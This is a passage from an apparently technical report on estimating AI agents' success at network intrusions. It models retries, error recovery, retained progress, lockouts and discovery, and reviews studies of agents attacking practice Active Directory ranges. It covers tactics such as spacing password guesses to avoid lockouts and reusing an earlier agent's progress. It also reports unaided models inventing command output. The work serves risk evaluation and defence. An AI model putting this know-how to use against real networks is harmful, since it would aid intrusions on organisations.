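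The researchers might instead mean that the agent fails 10% of the time after a success and more often after a failure. Its average failure rate is then above 10%, but its chance of completing all ten steps is still 35%, because the extra failures occur only in runs that have already failed. The shortfall must therefore arise because later parts of a task are less reliable even when the earlier parts succeeded, or because long tasks are harder from the start.

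The paper's appendix contains a flawed derivation of the opposite result. It correctly shows that correlation increases the variance in the number of failed steps, but wrongly concludes that fewer runs will have no failures. If ten steps each fail in 10% of runs, and always in the same runs, 90% of runs succeed completely, but the appendix's formula gives at most 0.6%.

The shortfall itself is also unusual. Applying the same calculation to all ten models gives:

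| Model | Short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Actual result on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
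| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and GLM-4.5 Air's shortfall is well within the margin of error. Shared causes could explain much of this, because each average combines tasks that suit the model with tasks that don't. The factor of four is also doubtful. Even a 30-minute task is six times as long as a five-minute one, and 0.758^6 is 19%, which would put Qwen3 30B above the prediction too. The ratio changes again if length is measured by the agent's actions. Typical software tasks took 4 to 6 actions when short and 15 to 25 when long, but some long document tasks took only 4 to 8.

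Other results suggest that the groups of tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Qwen3 30B did better on tasks of more than two hours (34.3%) than on those of 30 minutes to two hours. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret such early failures as a sign of correlated errors, but a failure in the first part can't result from an error in an earlier one. The longest tasks may instead have had harder first parts.

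### An equivalent experiment on intrusions

All this evidence comes from arithmetic, exam problems, programming and general agent tasks. None of the experiments involved an intrusion, so they show how errors can spread but not how much they lower an agent's chance of getting through a network. An evaluator could measure that, and separate the harm done by false beliefs from the harm done by changes to the network, by extending the comparison of saved and clean starts to four versions of each saved state. Each version would pair the agent's own notes or corrected notes with the network as the agent left it or a repaired network. Corrected notes would have to describe the network the agent faces, including any service it had broken.

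The evaluator should count how often the agent reaches the final objective as well as the next milestone, because a false belief may do no harm until several phases later. Another version with an irrelevant note the same length as the correction would show whether the extra text alone has an effect. In AppWorld, such a note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by almost 7 percentage points.

The evaluator would also have to compare the copies with the original run, not just with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. With a 20% failure rate, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases but differed from the original run in 20 of them. The snapshots had omitted the random-number generator's position, and adding it removed the differences.

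An experiment that inserts errors measures how much harm each one does, but the evaluator also needs to know how often agents make such errors on their own. For example, if a false note lowers the next phase's success rate from 80% to 50%, but only one run in ten reaches that phase with such a note, the average success rate there falls by only three percentage points.

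## Retries, recovery and saved progress

An agent that writes a false entry in its notes may later correct it, and an agent whose first login fails can usually try another password. Most of the calculations so far allowed only one try at each step and ended the run at the first failure. Allowing retries and corrections can raise the predicted success rate from about one run in ten to nine in ten. The gain depends on whether later tries differ from the failed ones and on how much earlier work survives a failure.

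### Independent retries

If each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all r tries fail with probability (1 − p)^r. The chance of completing the step is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^r

For ten steps at which each try succeeds 80% of the time, the formula gives:

| Tries allowed at each step | Success at one step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% |
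| 2 | 96% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 92% |

The agent needs few of the extra tries. It makes about 1.24 tries per step on average, including the first, or a little over 12 in a complete run. Restarting the whole intrusion after each failure works much less well, because every failure loses the progress from earlier steps. With one try at each step, three runs from the beginning give only a 29% chance that at least one succeeds.

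A test that starts from a prepared point in an intrusion should therefore allow as many tries as the agent would have in the intrusion itself. If evaluators stop each test at the first failed login, they will measure a success rate of 80% per step and predict that the agent completes all ten steps in 11% of runs. With up to three tries at each step, the same agent would complete 92% of runs.

The formula assumes that the agent can tell when a try has failed. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that attacks usually give a clear signal, since the attacker either gains access or doesn't. Exploration gives a weaker signal, and an agent that overlooks the wholesaler's shared drive has no reason to go back and search it. The formula also assumes that the agent can try again. An attacker can examine a program on its own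 computer from the same starting state as often as it likes, but a login page may lock the account after several failures, so a retry can end the run.

### Tries that fail for the same reason

An 80% success rate could mean that the agent always succeeds at a step in four networks out of five and never in the fifth. Allowing three tries would then leave the rate at 80%. In a milder case, the step is impossible for the agent in 10% of networks, and each try succeeds 89% of the time in the others. The success rate for a single try is again 80%, but retries can't raise the overall rate above 90%. If each of ten steps has its own 10% chance of being impossible, the agent can't complete more than 35% of its runs, however often it retries.

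A rough correction replaces the number of tries with a smaller "effective" number. *UpSkill*, a paper on training models to give more varied answers, uses one borrowed from survey statistics, where k is the number of tries and ρ is the correlation between their results:

effective tries = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, three tries count as 1.5 independent ones, and the success rate over ten steps falls from 92% to 39%. Unlimited tries would count as only two. *UpSkill* (2026) calls the correction crude, and it overestimates success when a step is impossible. In the milder case above, the correlation is 0.44, so unlimited tries would count as 2.25 independent ones. That gives a success rate of 97% per step, but the true limit is 90%.

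Retries can help coding agents far less than the formula predicts. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 series of 20 requests for changes to real programs, with each change building on the model's earlier work. On average, the models completed 51% of the series in a single run and 71% in at least one of eight runs. If the runs were independent, a 51% success rate would rise to over 99% after eight runs. Much of the difference arises because some series were harder than others, and different models failed on the same ones. In 16% of the series, all ten models failed on their first run, which would be expected in fewer than one series if their failures were independent.

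The gain from repeated runs also varied between models with similar single-run success rates. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 53% in one run to 64% in the best of eight, while GLM-5.3-Flash's rose from 51% to 78%. If intrusions followed the same pattern, an attacker who could start again unnoticed would do better with GLM-5.3-Flash, despite its slightly lower single-run rate.

An agent may fail at a step it could complete because it keeps repeating one failed idea. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes an older penetration-testing agent that gained access to a machine, then spent about six cycles trying variations of one approach to gaining further privileges. Its record already contained findings relevant to another route. Further variations would have added little, but one attempt at a different approach might have worked. Wei and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an older model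 on capture-the-flag challenges. More runs and longer runs both raised its success rate, with diminishing returns, but in some runs the agent kept issuing the same command even when given more time.

An evaluator can learn from the trajectories which kind of failure is limiting the agent. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five systems. Two researchers separated runs in which the agent chose the right attack but could not carry it out from runs in which it had the necessary tools and knowledge but lost its way. An agent that lacks a tool will probably fail again until somebody supplies it, whereas one that lost its way may succeed on a retry if it starts from a different idea.

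The record of a failed try can also make the next one worse, as in the experiments on contextual drag. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a formula for this. The first try succeeds with probability p0 and every later one with a lower probability p1, so the chance of success within K tries is:

p0 + (1 − p0) × [1 − (1 − p1)^(K − 1)]

If the first try at a step succeeds 80% of the time and each later try 50%, an agent allowed three tries will complete the step 95% of the time. It will then complete ten such steps in a row 60% of the time, compared with 92% if every try had an 80% chance. In this model, clearing the record of failed tries before each retry would restore the 92%, but a real agent would also lose whatever it had learned from the failures, such as which passwords don't work.

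Yang's evidence for the size of the effect is weak. A software company reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three, whereas independent tries would have given 98.6%. Yang's formula fits these figures exactly, but only because p1 could be set to whatever value made it fit. Tasks that the agent could never solve would produce the same gap. Yang accepts that explanation for two other systems, whose success rates fell 35 to 37 percentage points short of the prediction for independent tries even though each retry started afresh.

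### A model of recovery

Retrying a failed login is a simple case, because the agent knows at once that something went wrong. Other errors stay hidden for several steps, and the agent may repair them before they do any lasting harm. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe this with three states. A clean run contains no uncorrected error. A contaminated run contains one but can still succeed. A failed run can't. At each step, the run can change state in three ways:

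- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, when the agent repairs the error;
- a contaminated run fails with probability b.

In the wholesaler's network, the agent writes down the wrong owner for the password, and this error affects its later steps. It may notice the mistake when the login fails, reread the handover note and correct the entry. Or it may keep using the wrong name until the account locks and no other route is left.

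Take 100 runs with q = 0.1, r = 0.3 and b = 0.2. After the first step, 90 are clean and 10 are contaminated. At the second step, 9 of the 90 clean runs become contaminated. Of the 10 contaminated runs, 3 become clean, 2 fail and 5 stay as they are. That leaves 84 clean, 14 contaminated and 2 failed. Repeating the calculation gives the following averages:

| Point in the run | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
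|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| After 2 steps | 84 | 14 | 2 |
| After 3 steps | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| After 10 steps | 61 | 13 | 26 |
| After 10 steps, if the agent never repairs an error | 35 | 24 | 41 |

An evaluator who counted every error as a failure would predict that 35% of runs (0.9^10) get through ten steps. With repairs, 61% finish with no remaining error and another 13% are still running despite one. Whether those 13% count as successes depends on the objective. If the objective is to copy the payroll, a wrong entry in the agent's notes doesn't matter once it has made the copy.

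A contaminated run eventually becomes clean or fails, and the share that becomes clean is r/(r + b), here 60%. If errors are rare and repairs are quick, a long run therefore fails at a rate of about q × b/(r + b) per step. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented values, q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, over 100 steps. Without repairs, about 10% of runs avoid failure. With r = 0.25, the agent repairs five errors in six, so the failure rate drops to about 0.5% per step and about 60% of runs avoid failure.

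They conclude that survival over a long run depends mainly on the repair rate, but their illustration varies only that rate. The approximation suggests that preventing errors also matters, since halving q halves the failure rate regardless of the chance of repair.

### Evidence on repairs

One early coding agent was much less likely to complete an edit after a failed attempt. *SWE-agent* (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands for repairing software and rejected any edit that introduced a serious error, such as broken syntax. Overall, 90.5% of attempts at an edit eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after one failed edit. The agent had at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its 2,294 runs.

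The drop from 90.5% to 57.2% could occur even if the first failure did no damage. Difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so the edits that remain after a failure are harder than average. Suppose that 9.5% of edits were impossible for the agent and that it failed the rest 14% of the time on each independent try, with as many tries as it needed. It would eventually succeed at 90.5% of all edits. About 22% would fail at first, and it would eventually succeed at 57% of those, even though no failure made the next try harder. Wang and colleagues, who cite the *SWE-agent* figures, also warn that task difficulty may explain part of such gaps.

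Agents failed a request more often when their own earlier work contained an undetected mistake. To test whether this was due to the state of the program or the difficulty of the request, Cuadron and Gupta also had agents attempt the same requests from the original developers' correct program. The agents then failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Because the requests were the same, this part of the difference came from the state of the program.

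After an agent repaired a mistake, it failed the next request no more often than if the mistake had never happened. This supports the three-state model's assumption that a repaired run returns to the clean state. But agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of failing tests when nobody told them anything was wrong. After a single message that verification had failed, they repaired a third to a half of their mistakes in one round. Starting a fresh conversation without that message didn't help.

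The same experiments cast doubt on a constant repair rate. Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 try again each time a repair failed, telling them only that the result was still wrong. The first round repaired about 30% of mistakes, and eight rounds repaired 54% to 59%. A 30% chance in every round would have repaired 94%. No round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Telling the models once which tests failed helped as much as about three rounds without that information.

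An intruder gets some of this information without extra effort. When a password is refused, the agent learns what went wrong, much as it would from a named test, but an empty search result may mean either that the network contains nothing useful or that the agent looked in the wrong place. The repair rate in an intrusion therefore probably varies from phase to phase, and a rate from coding can't be used in its place.

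Agents also leave available evidence unused. Wang and colleagues used Claude to examine 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together on questions or programs. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but none of these responses fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

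We can't estimate r from these figures because the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent repaired its error and went on to succeed. Wang and colleagues have also not yet had people check Claude's annotations.

### What a failure erases

In the ten-step calculation, retrying a step worked far better than restarting the intrusion because the earlier steps stayed complete. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study how this difference affects the risk from a long series of attempts. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, while under full retention the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. They also analyse checkpoints, which save progress at only some milestones.

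Imagine an agent that must pass three milestones, succeeds at each with probability 1% per try and has 20 tries in all. Under full reset, it needs three successes in a row. The row can end at any try from the 3rd to the 20th, which gives 18 possible positions, each with a probability of one in a million. Under full retention, the three successes can fall on any three of the 20 tries, and there are 1,140 ways to choose them. For k milestones and B tries, adding up the possibilities gives these upper bounds:

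Full reset: (B − k + 1) × p^k

Full retention: [B! / (k! × (B − k)!)] × p^k

The bounds are slightly too high because they count some series of tries more than once. The actual chances are:

| What the agent keeps after a failure | Ways to place the successes | Chance of finishing within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 0.002% |
| The first milestone, once passed | 171 | 0.016% |
| Every milestone passed | 1,140 | 0.1% |

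More tries widen the gap between full reset and full retention. When B is large but success is still unlikely, the chance of success is approximately B × p^k under full reset and (B × p)^k / k! under full retention. Doubling the tries from 20 to 40 roughly doubles the chance under full reset, to 0.004%, but raises it to about 0.75% under full retention. The agent would need an average of 300 tries to finish with full retention and about a million with full reset.

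When an agent can save its progress, the number of tries it needs depends mostly on the longest stretch it must complete without a failure. If it has a 1% chance of passing each milestone on a given try, passing one takes about 100 tries and passing two in a row takes about 10,000. After a few thousand tries, an agent that saves its progress at the first milestone has almost certainly passed it, so whether it finishes depends on the other two.

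Wei and colleagues treat a target that retains the effects of earlier actions as a limit on the attacker and allow only one run against it, but such a target can also preserve the attacker's progress. A working password remains useful after ten failed attempts to reach the next machine, unless one of those failures alerts somebody.

### One record, two limits

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures on "Implement paper" to calculate how many tries an agent with that record could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result was at least 169 tries under full reset and 10 under full retention.

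The limit of 169 tries follows from the earlier limit of about 1 in 16,600 for a single complete run, which corresponds to a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. The total risk stays within 1% for up to 166 possible rows of four successes. The first row can't end before the fourth try, so the limit is three tries higher, at 169. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises it to 185. With full retention, an agent with the same success rates has less than a 1% chance of finishing within 10 tries and more than a 1% chance within 11.

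These limits count single tries at milestones, not complete runs. Under full reset, counting complete runs gives a similar limit of 166, because most runs end at the first milestone when success rates are this low.

Testing more also helps far less when the agent keeps its progress:

| Failures recorded at each of four milestones | Tries allowed under full reset | Tries allowed under full retention |
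|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the evidence multiplies the limit by roughly 11 to 15 under full reset but at most doubles it under full retention. To support a stricter limit of 0.01% over a million tries at four milestones, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures with no successes under full reset, and about 16 million under full retention.

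All these figures assume that the agent must pass every milestone in order, with no shortcuts. They also rely on the transport assumption, which is that prepared starts never understate the agent's chance of success, whatever happened earlier. The full-reset figures also assume that nothing the agent achieved survives a failure.

The transport assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures, or if a shared cause makes its attempts succeed or fail together. Even an accurate average success rate is therefore not enough for these limits.

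### Removing an intruder

The defender's response partly determines which rule applies, because repairing the damage somebody has noticed may not remove all of the intruder's progress. If the wholesaler discovers the intrusion, fixes the fault in its website, removes everything the intruder planted and changes every exposed password, the intruder has to gain access and find credentials again. If it rebuilds the web server but leaves the old password valid, the intruder needs a new way in but can skip the search for credentials.

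An intruder keeps its notes even after the defender removes it completely. The defender can make a stolen password useless, but a map of the network stays accurate until the network changes. A new run that starts with that map has a better chance than the first, so defenders may underestimate the risk if they treat removal as a full reset.

The value of a reset also depends on how good the agent is. Consider an intruder removed after six of ten steps:

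| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing from the start | Chance of finishing with six steps preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 41% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

These figures are for one try at each remaining step. Complete removal makes the weakest of these agents 64 times less likely to finish its next run, but it barely affects the strongest. Against an agent that strong, the defender gains more by changing the network so that the old route no longer works.

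Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) observed one AI model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. Their report from the research organisation RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, warns that agents may break into partly repaired systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest, and that this may make it harder to tell who carried out an attack.

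In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, people attempted three complete attack chains. Half of the participants had access to AI tools, and nearly all participants failed the harder chains. Sperisen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

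The targets had no defender trying to detect or remove an intruder. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can use another agent's progress when nobody interferes with it, but the warning about partial repair is an extrapolation. One observation is also not enough to estimate how often this happens or how much it helps.

Evaluators have begun to test directly whether an agent can make its progress last. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) contains 203 tasks in which an agent starts with access to a machine in an authorised cyber range. The agent must establish access that survives the loss of that starting point and other planned changes, without disrupting the business the machine supports. Its success rate on such tasks would help show how close a given network is to full retention after a given kind of repair.

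Inherited progress can also distort an evaluation. If evaluators don't restore a range between runs, the second agent may find a password or an open route that the first one left behind, and its success rate will partly reflect the first agent's work.

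## Mistakes that end the attempt

An agent that inherits an earlier run's progress may also inherit its damage, such as a locked account. Damage like this can also end the run that causes it. A terminal mistake is an error after which the run can no longer succeed. Retries can't fully make up for terminal mistakes, because each retry is another chance to make one.

### How much a mistake destroys

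Whether a mistake is terminal depends on what else the intruder has and how much time is left. These are four possible mistakes in the tile wholesaler's network:

| Mistake | What the intruder loses | When the run can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Too many wrong passwords lock an employee's account | One way into the accounts office | The lock expires in time, or another account works too |
| A failed attack crashes the stock database | Anything on that machine or reachable only through it | Staff restart it, or the route doesn't need it |
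| The agent breaks its only connection, through the web server | Access to everything inside the network | The fault in the website is still there |
| The wholesaler discovers the intrusion | Its access, and whatever the wholesaler repairs or changes | The wholesaler misses part of the intruder's access |

A 30-minute lockout uses up a quarter of a two-hour run and half of a one-hour run. If it starts in the last half hour and the agent has no other way in, the run is over. The same lockout would hardly matter to an intruder with weeks to work.

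If an agent accidentally crashes a server that an organization's employees or customers depend on, staff will probably restart it, so the loss may be temporary. But they may also investigate the crash and discover the intrusion. An agent that loses its only foothold has to gain access again, although it keeps its notes.

Discovery is the most serious of the four because it can spoil later attempts as well. An evaluator can restore the range and start again, but a real intruder would have to try again while the wholesaler is suspicious. This matters less to a criminal who doesn't care which company pays, because discovery rules out only one target of many unless the victim warns the others.

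### Three outcomes for each try

A try at a phase can succeed, fail harmlessly or end the run. Call the probabilities of these outcomes s, f and d, so that s + f + d = 1. A harmless failure leaves the agent exactly where it was, with the same chance P of eventually completing the phase. An agent with unlimited tries therefore either succeeds at once or fails harmlessly and faces the same odds again:

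P = s + f × P

Solving for P gives:

P = s / (1 − f) = s / (s + d)

If s is 0.6 and d is 0.05, the agent completes the phase 92% of the time. Without terminal mistakes, independent retries would always succeed eventually. The formula s/(s + d) has the same form as r/(r + b), the share of contaminated runs that become clean again, because in both cases the agent stays in one state until one of two events occurs.

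The chance of success with at most k tries is s × (1 − f^k) / (s + d). For two tries, this equals s × (1 + f).

Evaluators who record only whether each try succeeded can't use these formulas, because they don't know how the failures divide between f and d. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of single tries. Unlimited retries raise the success rate to 100% for an agent whose failures are all harmless, but leave it at 60% for one whose failures are all terminal.

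With unlimited tries, only the ratio of s to d matters. An agent that succeeds in 5% of tries and ruins the run in 1% will complete the phase 83% of the time, and so will one with rates of 50% and 10%. But the slow agent needs about 17 tries on average and the quick one fewer than two, and each try gives a defender another chance to notice. If c is the chance of discovery on any try, whatever its outcome, the formula becomes:

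P = s × (1 − c) / [1 − f × (1 − c)]

With a 1% chance of discovery per try, the quick agent still completes the phase 82% of the time, but the slow agent's rate falls to 71%.

The formulas also assume that s, f and d stay the same from one try to the next. Account lockouts break this assumption, because a network typically locks an account only after a fixed number of wrong passwords. An average d measured on fresh accounts would therefore be too low for an agent that starts with several failed logins already recorded.

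### A combined estimate for five phases

Suppose an evaluator has measured all three outcomes for each phase of the wholesaler's intrusion. With the invented rates below, the estimate for the whole intrusion depends heavily on how many tries the agent gets:

| Phase | s | f | d | One try | Up to two tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First access | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
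| 2. Learning the network | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| 3. Credentials | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 60% | 81% | 92% |
| 4. Moving to the accounts office | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 5. Copying the records | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| All five phases | | | | 27% | 65% | 85% |
| All five, if 30% of networks have no route at phase 3 | | | | 27% | 53% | 61% |

Allowing more tries per phase increases both successes and terminal mistakes. With one try per phase, 7% of runs end in a terminal mistake and 65% run out of tries without making one. With up to two tries, 13% end in a terminal mistake and 22% run out of tries. With unlimited tries, 15% of runs fail, all because of a terminal mistake.

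The last row of the table describes a mix of networks. In 30% of them, nobody has left a password where the agent could find it. The agent's average success rate on a single try at phase 3 is still 60%, so it must be 86% in the other networks (0.6 divided by 0.7), where d stays at 0.05. With two tries, the agent completes phase 3 in about 94% of those networks, or about 66% of all networks, and unlimited tries hardly raise that rate. Most of the remaining rise from 53% to 61% comes from retries at the other four phases.

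An agent could learn a lot from one harmless failure at phase 3. Suppose that in a network with no route, each try has a 5% chance of ending the run and otherwise fails harmlessly. The chance that the network has no route then rises from 30% to 81% after one harmless failure, and to 98% after two. If there is no route and the agent keeps trying anyway, it will continue until a mistake ends the run, which takes 20 tries on average.

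A successful try can also expose the agent. If every try in the original five-phase example has an additional 2% chance of exposing the agent, the three totals fall from 27%, 65% and 85% to 25%, 58% and 74%. The drop is largest with unlimited tries because a complete run then takes an average of 6.3 tries instead of five.

The table treats every terminal mistake as final, so an evaluator should check whether the agent has another account before counting a locked one in d. Suppose four-fifths of the terminal mistakes at phase 3 lock a single account, and the agent has one other account that would work as well. Its success rate at that phase with unlimited tries rises from 92% to 98%, and its rate for the whole intrusion rises from 85% to 90%.

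### Lockouts, overwritten settings and crashed services

Very little published research would help an evaluator put real numbers in the d column. The most relevant tests involve Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation's computers. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested an agent on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows servers with many deliberate weaknesses. The agent started inside the network, with OpenAI's o1 making the plans and GPT-4o carrying them out. In each of six two-hour runs, it took over between one and three accounts.

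Happe and Cito had instructed the agent to avoid account lockouts. In one run, it divided its list of suspected users into smaller groups and spaced out its password attempts by doing other tasks in between. When it detected a locked account, it commonly treated the lock as temporary and planned to retry later. The paper doesn't report the number of lockouts or show whether any blocked a route the agent needed.

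It gives no count of crashed services either, although Happe and Cito explain why crashes matter. An attack on a known weakness may succeed only some of the time, and a failed one can crash the machine. The crash ends the current line of attack and may also block others that would have gone through the same machine.

Invalid commands made up 35.9% of the total, but this figure is a poor guide to d. Many of these commands failed because the agent had left out or misnamed a parameter, and the tool rejected them at once with an error message. An agent can make many such harmless errors and still seldom do anything irreversible.

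Six runs would be too few to measure how often mistakes end a run, even if someone had counted them. Happe and Cito stopped when two runs in a row had produced no new accounts or leads, which is a sensible rule for finding out what an agent can reach. But a mistake that ends one run in ten has about a 50% chance of never appearing in six runs. They released their logs, and their replication report (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes the test setup and analysis scripts, so someone could still count the lockouts.

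The models are also old. Netidee, an Austrian funding programme for internet projects, reports that by spring 2026 a newer build of the same agent using Gemini 3 Flash reliably took control of one or two of GOAD's three domains (separately administered parts of the network) for less than two euros. A higher success rate doesn't show whether the agent has become more careful.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) gives some counts for newer models on GOAD. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 tried to break into the network with and without NeuroSploit, scaffolding that dos Santos built. NeuroSploit gives a model written instructions for each kind of attack and checks its actions before they run. The network was set to lock an account for 30 minutes after five failed logins.

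Without NeuroSploit, Opus 4.8 made four password-guessing attempts that went over this limit. All three models issued at least one command that would have locked an account in a real company. The study doesn't record whether accounts in the practice network actually locked or whether a run failed because of it. NeuroSploit reads the network's policy before any guessing starts. It slowed Opus 4.8 down three times and never had to block it.

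An intruder often overwrites a setting, such as a permission, on purpose, and the change rarely ends the intrusion by itself. But an agent that hasn't recorded the old value can't reliably undo the change, and the change may break a route the agent needs later or prompt somebody to investigate. NeuroSploit checked seven such changes during one test of Opus 4.8 and allowed five after the model had recorded the old value. It blocked one because the target was outside the agreed scope and another because the model hadn't recorded the old value. The study doesn't count overwritten settings for the unaided models or crashed services for any model.

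These figures aren't enough to estimate d, because dos Santos doesn't report the total number of password tries. The number of runs is also unclear, since the description of the method gives three for each model without NeuroSploit and the analysis of failures gives nine. The instructions quoted in the study told the unaided models to run a comprehensive test and didn't mention lockouts, so the four attempts may be due as much to a missing instruction as to a careless model.

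Mistakes that end an attempt probably don't explain why models did so much worse without NeuroSploit. Unaided models completed 9% to 25% of the stages in a set of multi-stage attacks, compared with 92% to 100% with NeuroSploit. Dos Santos sorted 193 failures by the unaided models into six categories. The most common was never attempting an available technique (42 cases), followed by inventing or embellishing a command's output (39). None of the categories covers a locked account, a crashed service or lost access, so either such failures were rare or the classification had no place for them.

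The comparison suggests that d depends on the scaffolding as well as the model. A program that checks the lockout limit can prevent a lockout even if the model has no more information about the network. That conclusion would be stronger if someone other than NeuroSploit's developer had run the test.

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* is a small pilot study by Ho, a Stanford student, mainly about service damage. Four models each spent up to 30 minutes attacking a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant, neither of which used Active Directory. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the target still worked for an ordinary user. The average share of checks passed was 85%. The targets passed every check in six of the eight runs. In the other two, both by Claude Haiku, the website passed 65% of checks and the plant passed 17%.

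The checks also covered whether chemicals were at safe levels, so the 17% doesn't mean that the plant was offline for the rest of the run. Haiku still found eight of the plant's ten listed weaknesses, while no other model found more than two. So disruption that would be an emergency for the owner needn't stop the agent, at least when nobody responds to it. An agent can also find weaknesses without causing disruption. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found one more weakness than Haiku and passed every check. The pilot ran each model only once on each target, so it shows that service damage can be measured but not how often it happens.

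### Costs that a test can hide

The usual design of these tests makes fatal mistakes look less serious than they are. Dos Santos restored a clean copy of the network before each run, and Ho also gave every run a fresh environment. Evaluators need these resets to keep runs comparable, but pass@k calculated from the results applies to a real intrusion only if the victim's network also resets between attempts.

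With up to two tries at each phase, the agent in the five-phase example succeeds in 65% of runs, so its pass@2 is 88%. If it can return to a real network after running out of tries but not after a terminal mistake, its chance of succeeding within two runs is only 80%. As the number of runs grows, pass@k approaches 100%, but the agent's real chance approaches 84%. The formula for this limit is again s/(s + d), with s and d now the chances of success and of a terminal mistake per run instead of per try, which gives 0.654 / (0.654 + 0.128).

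Prepared starts reset the network even more often, at every phase, so an account the agent locks in phase 3 is open again when the phase 4 test begins. If evaluators also restore the network after each failed try and let the agent try again, every terminal mistake becomes a harmless failure. In the five-phase example, they would predict a 72% chance of success instead of 65% with up to two tries, and 100% instead of 85% with unlimited tries.

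Some simulated networks go further and disable lockouts, so a wrong guess has no consequences. Happe and Cito object because in a real network, a password that is wrong by a single character may count towards a lockout. Disabling lockouts sets the part of d that comes from them to zero, whatever the agent does.

Most ranges also have no defenders. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The institute therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. NeuroSploit faced no defenders either, and dos Santos says it would almost certainly do worse in a monitored network. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to such evaluations, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026)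 compares attackers on the same infrastructure with and without defenders.

An evaluator can't correct for missing defenders just by adding a chance of discovery to the formula. When noise carries no penalty, an agent may choose a fast, noisy approach that would fail in a monitored network, and the evaluator measures s for that approach. If the agent knew somebody was watching, it might work more quietly, which could lower both s and the chance of discovery on each try. The evaluator would have to measure s again under those conditions.

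Faults in the test setup distort results in the opposite direction, making the agent look worse than it is. Happe and Cito's software stopped any command after ten minutes, so the agent could lose a twelfth of its two-hour run when a program waited for typed input. In dos Santos's study, Opus 4.6 failed two stages because of incorrect commands. It corrected them after one retry, but by then it had exceeded the time limit for the stage.

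Equipment faults can also look like terminal mistakes. If a broken connection ends 2% of tries, the estimate for unlimited tries in the five-phase example falls from 85% to 74%, the same drop as with a 2% chance of discovery. A test with unreliable equipment and no defenders might therefore give roughly the right total, but because of faults rather than discovery. To tell faults from discovery, evaluators need a record of how each run ended, like the one Liu and colleagues' software keeps.

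Error messages can also make it hard for the agent to tell a mistake it can correct from one that ends the attempt. Many of the tools in Happe and Cito's tests reported a rejected login as a network problem, so the researchers told the agent to assume the network was working. This helped it recognise a wrong password, but if an agent with the same instruction crashed a service, it might keep looking for a mistake in its command.

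Even with good records, measuring a small d takes many tries. If an agent makes no terminal mistake in 20 tries at a phase, the 95% upper bound on d is 14%. If d were that high, an agent with an s of 0.6 would complete the phase only 81% of the time, even with unlimited retries. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 tries without a terminal mistake.

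## What agents did in simulated networks

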